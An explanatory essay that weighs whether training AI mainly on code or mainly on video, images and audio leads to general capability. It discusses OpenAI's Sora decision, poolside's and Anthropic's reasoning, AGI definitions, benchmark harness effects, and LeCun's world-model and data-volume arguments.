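# Whether code generation is the route to stronger general AI capability

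## What does it mean to say that code is the route to general AI?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what a model should mainly learn from to become good at most things. Some favour a software-first strategy, in which they put programming at the centre of training and expect other abilities to follow. Others think text and code leave out most of how the physical world works, so they favour a multimodal-first strategy, centred on video, images and audio. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced this choice in spring 2026. It announced the end of its video generator, Sora, and kept its main effort for the GPT series, the language models behind ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President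 Greg Brockman* that text models are going to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), though he agreed that OpenAI was making a bet and might miss something by it.

### How developers build a current model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. The big ones have hundreds of billions. Work on a new model begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage. Developers gather an enormous pile of web pages, books and program code, cut it into tokens (pieces of words or of code), and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. For every prediction the model spreads probability over all the tokens it knows, and the training program computes a penalty:

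$$-\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{the tokens before it})$$

If a model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gave only 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, physics and Python to the extent that they help it predict tokens, without anyone programming them in. This is why the composition of the training data matters so much to the argument.

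Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any document but has had no practice at completing tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) provides that practice. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The scoring is the hard part. Brockman told Kantrowitz that developers started with mathematics and programming because there "you have a perfect verifier". Code, for example, either passes its tests or fails them. A score that a program can compute without human judgement is called a verifiable reward. Tasks such as writing a poem have no such reward, so developers increasingly use another model to score the attempts against a rubric. This makes RL possible for more kinds of task, but the scores then include the scoring model's mistakes.

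Developers then connect the model to tools through ordinary software, known as a harness, that gives it files and web pages, carries out the commands it issues and returns the results. A coding agent is a language model in such a harness that writes, runs and corrects programs over many steps with little supervision. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that developers freeze the model's parameters once training ends, so the agent does not learn on the job as a new employee would.

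The same kind of model can also process images and sound, since developers can split a picture into tokens too. Leading language models accept images either because they are natively multimodal, meaning they learned from several kinds of data together from the start, or because developers added vision afterwards. Brockman said GPT "doesn't just mean text", because speech and ChatGPT's image generator run on the same architecture, but he put Sora on "a different branch of the tech tree". Developers who favour software also train on ordinary prose, because an agent has to understand a bug report before it can fix the bug. So the two strategies differ in emphasis, that is, in where developers put additional computing power, data and staff time.

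Much of the multimodal-first camp is interested in world models, which predict how a situation will change, often in response to an action. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions, and uses it to try things out before acting. The article also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who finds the term so loose that it can mean whatever current AI lacks.

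Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, learned first from over a million hours of video and a million images, and then from about 62 hours of robot-control data, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). It predicts abstract features, such as where an object is and which way it is moving, rather than the colour of every future pixel. A planner can then compare the likely results of several movements before the robot makes one. In controlled laboratories, robot arms using it completed 65% to 80% of their pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects and settings.

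A system from outside this branch can also arrive at a world model. The ARC Prize foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on games the model had not seen before, and observed it writing out each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls these rules "compact symbolic world models". The term "world model" alone therefore doesn't separate the two camps, although a closed puzzle with fixed rules is far easier to model than a cluttered kitchen.

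### What counts as general

General capability is how well one system performs across many unlike tasks, including tasks it was not trained for. It comes in degrees. "AGI" usually means some threshold of general capability, but there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes definitions by which the same system can either count as AGI or not, depending on how one turns them into a test. It also cites a survey from two decades ago that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

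Astra's release showed how much people disagree about what counts as AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. The researcher Gary Marcus replied that Astra might satisfy one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could already attempt almost any task. He treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

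The dispute is about more than words because a definition of general AI can favor code or video. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Two of the ten abilities are visual and auditory processing, so a model that can neither see nor hear cannot score above 80%, however well it programs. Those two abilities account for ten of the thirty percentage points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. The definition leaves out motor skills. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, also lists ten faculties, but counts motor movements among the outputs a general system should produce.

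At the other end, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* requires only that an AI match most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there. This definition excludes physical tasks, so it suits a software-first developer well. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* reports that François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and ranks current language models very low on it. His definition would not suit a developer that relies on sheer breadth of training.

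An overall score for general AI also depends on how the scores for separate abilities are combined. GPT-5 scores 57% on a plain average despite a zero for long-term memory storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average for this reason and proposes a family of averages in which an exponent sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so the single zero reduces GPT-5's total to zero. The choice of average matters for the software-first strategy because a model that programs very well but has poor vision scores respectably on a plain average and badly on a strict one.

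Scores depend on the harness too. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games mentioned above, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Press reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that much the same changes tripled Sol's results. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the harness, but concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

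The dispute over code can still be tested. Researchers can measure how scores on particular tasks change when developers change only the training, without deciding where the threshold for general AI lies.

### Three claims about code

The founders of the AI company poolside have a slogan, *First Code, Then AGI*, which Bronsdon (2025) used as the title of a podcast episode. It is a good slogan partly because it fits three quite different beliefs about how a developer gets from code to AGI.

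One belief is that a model pretrained on a lot of program code reasons better about other things. To test this, developers would train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, replace some of the prose with code in one of them, and compare the two on tasks that involve no programming. If the model trained on code does no better, the claim fails. The total number of tokens must stay fixed because adding code to the same prose would also give the model more training. It would also count against the claim if other orderly material, such as mathematics, produced the same improvement. Even a positive result could have modest implications, since code might help only up to some share of the training data and be useless or harmful beyond it.

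A separate belief is that a model trained by RL to write programs, with automatic feedback, learns habits such as planning, checking and recovering from errors, and then uses them on other kinds of tasks. Researchers call this transfer, which means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. The claim fails if RL on programming alone raises programming scores but doesn't improve performance in law, medicine or everyday planning.

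Released products are poor evidence either way. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the technology under Codex is "mostly not about code at all" and that people use it for spreadsheets and video editing, which sounds like transfer. But OpenAI also trains on a widening range of other tasks, so nobody outside the company can tell which training produced which skill. Brockman also said that OpenAI's models had the best results in programming competitions but fell behind on ordinary software work because they had never been exposed to a real, messy codebase, and the company had to build training environments for that. If practice at contest problems carries over imperfectly even to ordinary programming, we should want good evidence before assuming that it carries over to fields like law.

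The remaining belief is that a model that programs well can speed up AI research, and that the faster research will then supply whatever is missing. In its full form this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. This belief doesn't require coding skill to transfer, so the model could be bad at everything else. Its work could even lead to the discovery that the missing ingredient was video, in which case coding would have been the route even though the multimodal-first camp was right about what was missing.

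A widening gap between the amount of code that agents write and the rate at which new models gain abilities would be evidence against this claim. It would suggest that progress is limited by computing power, the time experiments take, or judgement about which experiments are worth running. The claim would also fail if the missing abilities depended on data that programming cannot produce, such as long experience of handling objects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, with humans still central to the work. These figures measure the agents' help with research, but not how much sooner that help leads to a better model.

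### Three claims about images, sound and video

The case for sensory data likewise contains two claims, and one famous calculation is often used to support both. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, repeated it in an interview that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported in November 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At three bytes a token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives some 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total. So a small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes alone as the largest models get from nearly all the public text online.

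LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI, because sensory data teaches things that text cannot. His arithmetic doesn't establish this, because bytes measure only volume, and most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats what reached it in the second before. V-JEPA 2 works as well as it does partly because it discards most of the picture. A better test is whether models trained only on text and code fail physical and spatial questions that a model trained with video gets right. If they do equally well, or if adding video doesn't change their scores, that would be evidence against his claim.

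蒋 describes a 2024 experiment in which a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi routes gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, apparently because it had not learned a map of the streets. This is suggestive evidence of failure, but a model trained only on directions is a limited proxy for one trained on most of the internet.

The arithmetic does support a claim about supply. If 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text there is, developers who want to keep enlarging pretraining will need another source of data, and there is a great deal of video. This could be true even if video taught models nothing that text doesn't. It would be wrong, or at least premature, if developers kept improving their models on the text they have, for instance through more RL, or if training on the same text again improved models more than training on video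 with the same computing power. Brockman attributed OpenAI's decision about Sora to limited computing power, and having more data to process does little to help with that.

The last claim, that sensory data is necessary but only for physical tasks, partly agrees with both camps. OpenAI's plans fit this claim, since Sora's research team is to continue working on world simulation for robotics while the GPT series does everything else. Someone who accepts the claim can also agree with LeCun that video teaches things text cannot, provided those things matter only for robotics.

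Evidence that training on video improves non-physical work would refute this view. Advocates of world models expect such an improvement. According to Transformer, they suspect that a better grasp of cause and effect would help a system break a goal such as entering a new market into steps and sub-steps, which language models still do unreliably. For now, simulating actions before taking them works only on fairly short and specific tasks, so their expectation is unconfirmed. Until it is confirmed, a person who defines general capability as work at a computer can accept that robots need video and still regard software as the whole route. That position isn't open to someone who includes motor movements in the definition, as Burnell and colleagues do.

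## Why do some developers put software first?

Warner and Kant founded Poolside on the idea that mastering software development is the fastest path to AGI, as they explain in *Poolside's journey to AGI*. They mean long projects with many steps, in which a programmer has to understand how some part of the world works, make plans and weigh alternatives. They believe a model that can do this for software will be able to reason and plan in general. Poolside plans to help professional developers first, then let anyone build software with the AI leading and the person assisting, and finally extend the same abilities to all other fields.

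Warner and Kant say the least about the last step, although general capability depends on it. They describe several of their technical beliefs as "weakly held", such as the belief that a company must train its own model from scratch because further training of an existing one won't produce major new abilities. They don't include the belief that software skill generalizes among these.

In a second post, *Poolside's journey to AGI*, Wang, Zinov and colleagues give the reasoning in more detail, starting from a shortage of data. The web mostly contains finished work, such as a program or a physics textbook, without the thinking that went into it, and difficult, high-quality material is limited. RL gets around this because the model's own attempts at a task become new training data. A developer who believes this needs a field in which a model can make a huge number of attempts and have each one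 scored.

Developers who put software first call it "a proxy for general intelligence" because it takes broad knowledge, planning and intricate reasoning. Compilers (programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run), tests and speed measurements score each attempt automatically. And the work happens entirely on a computer, unlike robotics, which involves handling physical objects. Poolside already runs millions of practice environments based on open-source projects, where agents can change a program, build it and test it. Wang and colleagues also claim that language is the densest form in which people record what they know, and that a system able to reason in language will learn images and physical action much more easily.

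Software is convenient for training agents because the work doesn't involve the physical world. A thousand copies of an agent can try a thousand repairs to the same program at once, and a failed repair breaks nothing. But this convenience only determines which abilities a developer can train easily, and those may not be the ones a general system lacks.

### What automatic checks miss

Automatic scoring works well once somebody has decided what the program should do. Suppose a shop wants software that gives loyal customers 10% off. A test can confirm that the price drops by 10%, but only after someone has decided whether "loyal" means having placed five orders or having had an account for a year, and what happens when a customer returns an order. Getting those answers from the shop can be much of the job. Tests can also miss differences in design. RL that scores only the tests gives equal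 reward to two programs that pass them today, even if one will take an afternoon to adapt when the tax rules change and the other will take a month.

MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) describes a paper from the university's computer science laboratory and several other institutions on the many software-engineering tasks beyond writing code and the bottlenecks AI faces in them. The article's examples of tedious programming work include finding race conditions, which are errors that occur only when parts of a program happen to run in a particular order. A faulty program can therefore pass its tests a hundred times. Models have improved a lot since July 2025, but however good the model is, a test still checks only what its author thought of.

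Wang and colleagues have a partial answer. They expect agents to also work on live systems and learn from runtime logs and from how well the software performs for its users. This feedback would catch some things that tests miss, such as a page that loads too slowly. It would be a poor guide to how maintainable the software is, because the problems from a bad design appear months later and could have many causes. Having another model grade the design would lose the objective score that made software attractive.

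### Can software stand in for everything else?

The fact that programming requires reasoning doesn't show that training a model on software will produce reasoning that works elsewhere. Chess also requires planning and weighing alternatives, and for about twenty years the best chess programs have beaten every human player without being able to do anything else. Programming skill may be a reasonable sign of general intelligence when hiring people, because in people the two tend to go together, but that doesn't mean they will in a model. Poolside needs to show that the reasoning carries over, but assumes it does by using the word "proxy".

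Kant has a reply of sorts, quoted in Air Street Press (2025), an investor's publication: "you can't separate reasoning capabilities from general intelligence". This is more plausible for a language model than for a chess program, because a language model starts with a great deal of general knowledge. But it is still an assertion, and neither of poolside's posts reports an experiment in which the company trained a model on software and saw it improve at something else.

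Poolside's two main premises are also hard to hold together, because its argument needs software to be both a good proxy for general intelligence and easy to score automatically. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted that AI might do all of software engineering within a year or two. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked whether this included setting technical direction and understanding the context of a problem. Amodei said it did. Patel answered that this sounded "AGI-complete", meaning that a system could do it only if it could do nearly everything else as well. Work that broad is a good proxy for general intelligence, almost by definition, but no program can score it automatically. Programs can easily score the narrower task of making tests pass, which looks much less like general intelligence.

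Patel also suggested that AI made fast progress in code because a codebase serves as a written memory. A programmer or a model can learn much of what there is to know about a project by reading its files, but Patel's video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei replied that coding agents show how reading can replace months of learning on the job, as long as the material exists. That seems right, but many jobs lack such material, so rapid progress in software is a doubtful guide to progress elsewhere.

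Amodei's own account of why models generalize counts against training on software alone. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, didn't generalize well to other kinds of text. Generalization appeared with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad collection of web pages. He expects RL to broaden in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, generality comes from the variety of tasks, and code is one early stage. A developer could still sensibly begin with code, because the methods and computing systems it builds for RL on code would be useful in the next field even if the model's skill didn't carry over.

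### Language before pictures

Poolside's remaining premises favour language over images and have little to do with code in particular. Wang and colleagues argue that people compress a lot of sensory detail into a few symbols when they describe the world in words, and that a model has to develop a detailed understanding of objects and causes to interpret those descriptions. Language also has a nested structure, and they expect practice with it to help a model break a three-dimensional scene or a movement into parts. The model could then learn to see or move mostly by learning to translate, for example from pictures to captions or from plans to motor commands, and would need far fewer examples.

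This is in some tension with their opening complaint that when people compress their experience into language, a model loses both the human thinking and the "real-world inputs" behind the finished text. They hope to recover the thinking through RL, by having the model try different lines of thought until it finds ones that explain the text. It is harder to see how a model could recover an input that nobody wrote down, such as how hard one has to push a particular door.

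The amount of data matters as well as its density. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the team that built OpenAI's video generator accepts that video contains less intelligence per bit than text, but points out that there is vastly more video, so it could still contain more intelligence in total. A model can also get a head start on physical tasks without language, as Meta's V-JEPA 2 did from images and video. Researchers could compare pretraining on language with pretraining on images and video by counting how many robot trials a model needs after each.

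### OpenAI's bet on text models

Greg Brockman's argument overlaps with poolside's, but he defends text models in general rather than code. He told Kantrowitz in April 2026 that the debate over how far such models can go was settled, and that OpenAI had "line of sight" to AGI. His main example was a physicist who had been working on a problem for some time, gave it to an OpenAI model and had a solution twelve hours later. But a physicist can state such a problem in words and equations, so the example does little to show whether a text model can understand a situation nobody has described for it. The Decoder notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shares LeCun's doubt that large language models alone will be enough.

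Brockman's idea of AGI also makes his claim easier to defend because, like One Useful Thing's definition, it leaves out physical work. He put OpenAI 70% to 80% of the way to AGI, and expected that within a couple of years AI would manage almost any intellectual task people do with a computer.

The rest of his argument concerns resources. OpenAI's top two priorities are a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and Brockman said the company lacks the computing power to support even those fully. Keeping Sora would have meant developing a second kind of model alongside GPT, which already handles speech and ChatGPT's popular image generation. He called the choice a matter of "sequencing and timing", not a judgment about the relative importance of text and video. He answered "absolutely, yes" when asked whether OpenAI might miss something.

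That position is more modest than "line of sight" suggests. A company short of computing power can have good reason to drop video even if AGI will eventually require it. We can infer more from OpenAI's decision about what the company expects to produce results soonest than about what a general system will eventually need.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's leaders give a less theoretical account. Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he called "totally meaningless" in a July 2025 interview (The Singju Post, 2025). He said Anthropic had been trying to improve its models at many things, and coding stood out as valuable. One of the best engineers he had worked with told him that every earlier coding model had been useless to him, but the new one had done something the engineer couldn't do himself. Developers adopted the model quickly after its release, and Anthropic "kind of doubled down on it".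 Amodei said he found code especially interesting because people adopt it fast and because a model that is better at coding helps Anthropic develop the next one.

He told Patel in early 2026 that he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". A summary of an interview with his co-founder Jack Clark, in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (2026), also describes automated coding as a surprising result of using more computing power. So Anthropic doesn't seem to have started from a theory like poolside's.

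Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began as a way to speed up the company's own research. Amodei told Patel that around the start of 2025 he thought the models had become good enough to make a real difference to that work, and he encouraged employees to experiment. The tool spread quickly inside the company, which then decided to sell it. Anthropic's programmers used it every day and could say at once what was wrong with it. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, gave this as the reason Anthropic launched a coding product and not a pharmaceutical company.

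Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in Zeff's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025) that the company wanted AI to carry out longer and more complicated tasks, and that answering one question at a time was too limiting. He said people get things done by trying something, looking at the result and correcting it, as when a programmer writes code, runs it and fixes the bugs. He also thought that RL had much more room to grow than pretraining, which will eventually run short of data. On this view, code is a good way for a model to practise a way of working that many other jobs share. This is close to poolside's premise, though Kaplan didn't claim that skill at code would carry over without training on the other jobs.

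Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that a program can verify to tasks that it can't, but he gave no figures. He still had some doubt about the next ten years because of these unverifiable tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery and writing a novel.

### How much does revenue explain?

Amodei attributes the faster growth of Anthropic's coding business largely to its customers rather than to intelligence. He told Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that programmers are socially and technically close to the people who build AI and are used to trying new tools. A bank or an insurer takes much longer to change how its thousands of employees work. He called code an "early indicator" of what would happen in other fields, and Anthropic has similarly suggested that the use of Claude Code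 may preview where knowledge work is going. These are forecasts about adoption, and they could come true even if Anthropic had to train its models separately for every field.

Amodei said in the July 2025 interview that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023 and to $1 billion in 2024, and was running at around $4.5 billion a year by the middle of 2025. That figure covers all its business, and he didn't say how much of it came from code. But he told Collison that getting another $200 million from a coding start-up would take an order of magnitude less effort than winning a defence contract worth up to that amount.

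Warner and Kant also say openly that they put products for developers first partly because poolside needs income to survive and pursue its distant goal. *Announcing our $500 million fundraise to make progress towards AGI* (Warner and Kant, 2024) presents the money as a means to general AI. The argument that software leads to AGI helps raise such sums because it offers investors a product that can be sold soon and the prospect of something far larger later. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want it tested by people who aren't using it to raise money.

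Some of the business reasons aren't specific to code and would apply equally to a company that specialized in chemistry. In Chang's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the interviewer asked whether the bet on coding and enterprise customers had been a values decision or a business decision. Amodei answered only about enterprise. He said that consumer products reward a company for holding people's attention, whereas businesses pay for useful work such as finding cures. A year earlier, he had said that if a model improved from undergraduate to doctoral level in biochemistry, perhaps 1% of consumers would care, but a drug company might pay ten times as much for it.

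Revenue can't be the whole explanation, though. Amodei told Collison that Anthropic works on science and biomedicine more than their immediate profitability would justify. Faster research would also be valuable even if no customer paid for Claude Code. And some founders chose software before the rush of paying customers that Amodei describes. Poolside was founded in April 2023. Eric Steinberger started Magic to automate the software engineering needed to build AGI, after realizing in 2022 that AGI was closer than he had thought, according to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*.

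The larger companies committed further to coding once demand was clear. Anthropic increased its focus on coding after seeing how popular its coding models were, and Brockman said OpenAI got "very serious" about everyday software work around the middle of 2025, when it was behind. Demand would have justified both decisions even if learning to code didn't improve a model's other abilities, so they are only weak evidence that it does.

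## Why do others put video, images and audio first?

Before OpenAI gave up Sora, its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the project in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*. He admitted that Sora doesn't look relevant to AGI on the surface, but he bet that really great world models would be "much more important to AGI than people think". He also said language models could go far enough to make something that figures out the next breakthrough. These views are compatible, but OpenAI was short of computing power and had to put one first, and it chose language models.

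People who would put video, images and audio first disagree about what video provides, and some of their arguments are more about robots than about general capability.

### What is hard to put into words

Demis Hassabis led Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (AFP, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he conceded that language contains more information about the world than perhaps even linguists had imagined. He thinks it still leaves out a lot about where things are and how they move, partly because people rarely write such things down and partly because some experiences, such as smell or the angles of a robot's motors, are hard to put into words.

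A motor angle is a number, so a language model could read a log of motor angles as easily as it reads a spreadsheet, but few such logs exist. Part of what Hassabis describes is therefore a shortage of recorded data, which developers could in principle fix with more text. Smell may be something words can't convey, but training on video wouldn't supply it either.

Hassabis also argues that a model that can generate a realistic world must in some sense have understood it. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 learned some intuitive physics, such as how liquids flow and how objects cast shadows, from a few billion videos. When the podcast's host, Hannah Fry, pointed out that a video can look right and still get the physics wrong, he agreed and said DeepMind was using game engines, which calculate physics accurately, to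 build a test.

His broadest claim is about planning, and if it is right, video matters for more than robots. He told Semafor in May 2026 that he could imagine an AI planning in visuals instead of text tokens, as people do. He said AIs might find a way to avoid this, but he was almost certain they wouldn't.

He makes a related argument about scientific creativity. His "Einstein test" is to train a model only on what people knew by 1910 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *the link between AI for art and AI for science*, Albergotti (2026) connects this to Einstein's habit of picturing himself on a train near the speed of light, and suggests that the missing ability may come from training on pictures and sound. A model that failed the test would be missing some ability, but not necessarily a visual one, since Einstein also needed years of mathematics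 to turn his pictures into a theory.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs. He named continual learning after release, better memory, more efficient use of the context window (the material a model can take in at once) and better long-term planning, but no particular kind of data. He was sure that large foundation models, which are broadly trained models such as GPT and Google's Gemini, would be a key component, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a January 2026 panel at Davos, he said that world models and continual learning will be critical if AI systems can't reach AGI by improving themselves, which makes world models partly a fallback.

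In June 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether the path to AGI runs through text-based models that write software or through multimodal ones. He replied that DeepMind bets on several approaches and is also pushing hard on coding, but that a "full AGI system" must understand the physical world (*DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent*, 2026). He named robots and assistants on smart glasses as the applications that need this understanding. His definition of AGI includes physical skill up to the level of elite athletes, so his conclusion follows partly from his definition. Google co-founder Sergey Brin also regards the physical world as the missing piece, and he says a debate over how to define AGI is emerging (Liang, 2026, *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*).

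### Planning by predicting consequences

Yann LeCun left Meta in December 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models. According to 蒋, LeCun can't imagine a true agent that can't foresee the consequences of its own actions, and he thinks an agent should learn to foresee them by observing the world. He regards a world model as a key component of an intelligent system but doesn't claim it is the whole system.

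LeCun thinks the obvious way to train such a model, having it predict the next frame of a video, fails. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his reason. When a camera pans across a room, nobody can know exactly what will come into view, so a model that must predict every pixel produces a blurry average. Suppose, for example, that a ball is equally likely to roll to position −1 or +1, and training penalizes the square of the model's error. Guessing +1 gives an average penalty of 2, because the error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Guessing 0 gives a penalty of 1 every time, which is the lowest possible average. The model therefore learns to predict 0, even though the ball never ends up there.

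LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the basis of V-JEPA 2. One part of the system, an encoder $E$, turns what the camera sees into a short list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ tries to predict the later list from the earlier one:

$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(\text{now})) - E(\text{later}) \rVert^2$$

The encoder can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree, so the predictor doesn't have to guess them. But if the encoder ignored everything and produced the same numbers for every scene, the prediction error would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. Developers have to build in safeguards against this, and even then they don't know whether the encoder has kept what a planner will need. Randall Balestriero, who has worked on JEPA with LeCun, says in 蒋's article that this is the biggest unknown.

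Danijar Hafner of DeepMind doubts that a system has to discard so much visual detail. His Dreamer 4 trained on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft and learned to reconstruct the pixels, but it also predicts in an abstract space. It learned to mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions, by practising inside its own model of the game.

The argument about planning is convincing when mistakes are hard to undo. A household robot should be able to predict that a glass will break without dropping it. A coding agent can undo a failed change, so trying the change is often easier and more accurate than predicting its result. Software developers can therefore accept everything LeCun says about agents and still see little need for video in their own work. They would need a predictive model for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to every customer, but video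 seems unlikely to teach it how customers react.

### Has a child seen more than a language model has read?

With the figures LeCun used in November 2026, a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about $1.15 \times 10^{14}$ bytes over 16,000 waking hours, against roughly $10^{14}$ bytes of text for a large language model. He has used quite different numbers at other times. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second and the text at only $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 1 megabyte a second. Each version, worked out without his rounding, gives a different answer:

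| Optic nerve, per second | Child's total by age four | Text corpus | Child's total ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MB | $1.15 \times 10^{15}$ bytes | $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes | about 58 |
| 2 MB | $1.15 \times 10^{14}$ bytes | $10^{14}$ bytes | about 1.2 |
| 1 MB | $5.8 \times 10^{13}$ bytes | $10^{14}$ bytes | about 0.6 |

So the child has received either far more data than the model or somewhat less. LeCun has drawn much the same conclusion each time, which suggests that the conclusion doesn't really depend on the arithmetic.

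Compression shows roughly how much of the visual data is repetition. Uncompressed high-definition video takes up roughly 150 megabytes a second, while a streaming service uses less than one megabyte a second to send a picture that looks almost the same. Ordinary compression software shrinks English text only to about a third or a quarter of its size. In LeCun's favour, the eye does some compression before the signal reaches the optic nerve, since the retina has about a hundred times as many light-sensitive cells as the nerve has fibres. Some redundancy is also useful, because a model can learn to predict the next moment only if it partly resembles the last.

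People born blind are a harder case for him. They receive almost none of these $10^{14}$ bytes and still grow up to reason, plan and hold down jobs, so general intelligence in people doesn't require a huge volume of visual data. Their example doesn't show that text would be enough, though, because they still have touch, hearing and bodies that move.

V-JEPA 2 casts doubt on the idea that the volume of data is what matters. The model was trained on a million hours of video, more than sixty times the waking life of a four-year-old, yet it could do much less with a robot arm than a four-year-old can do with a hand.

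Bill Peebles, who led OpenAI's Sora team, made a more careful argument to Sequoia Capital that there is enough video to make up for how little information each byte carries. If there were a thousand times as many bytes of video as of text, video would hold more information in total as long as each byte carried more than a thousandth as much. Using all that video would still take a lot of computing, because the computing needed rises with the number of bytes a model processes, including the nearly useless ones.

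### Watching and acting

Companies that build world models for robots have a more practical argument. Few people have recorded what a robot's joints do while it folds a shirt, but there are many videos of people folding shirts.

General Intuition trains its models on video game clips paired with a record of the player's actions. Its founder, De Witte, explains in *World Models* why the actions matter. An ordinary video model learns $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$, the probability of the next frame given the current one. A world model, as he defines it, learns $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of the next state of the world given the current state and the action $a_t$. The difference matters because things can occur together without one causing the other. A model trained only on dashcam footage will associate moving windscreen wipers with rain, and could wrongly predict that switching them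 on will make it rain. Recordings that include both the driver's actions and the weather give the model a chance to learn what the wipers actually affect.

De Witte also claims that predicting a scene with a neural network takes less computation than simulating it. A conventional simulation of a football crowd must track every fan, and if it also tracks how each pair of fans interacts, 50,000 fans mean over a billion pairs. A neural network predicts the whole stadium in one pass, using the same amount of computation however many people are in it. It can do this only by approximating from patterns in its training data, which is good enough for a cheering crowd but less so when the answer depends on one particular fan.

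He says world models offer a path to general intelligence "that language and code alone cannot". He reasons that being human means spending a lifetime acting on what one experiences. But he admits that the field has so far mostly produced impressive videos and 3D worlds, while language models solve open problems in mathematics. His evidence supports the narrower claim that world models suit tasks requiring close attention to space and time.

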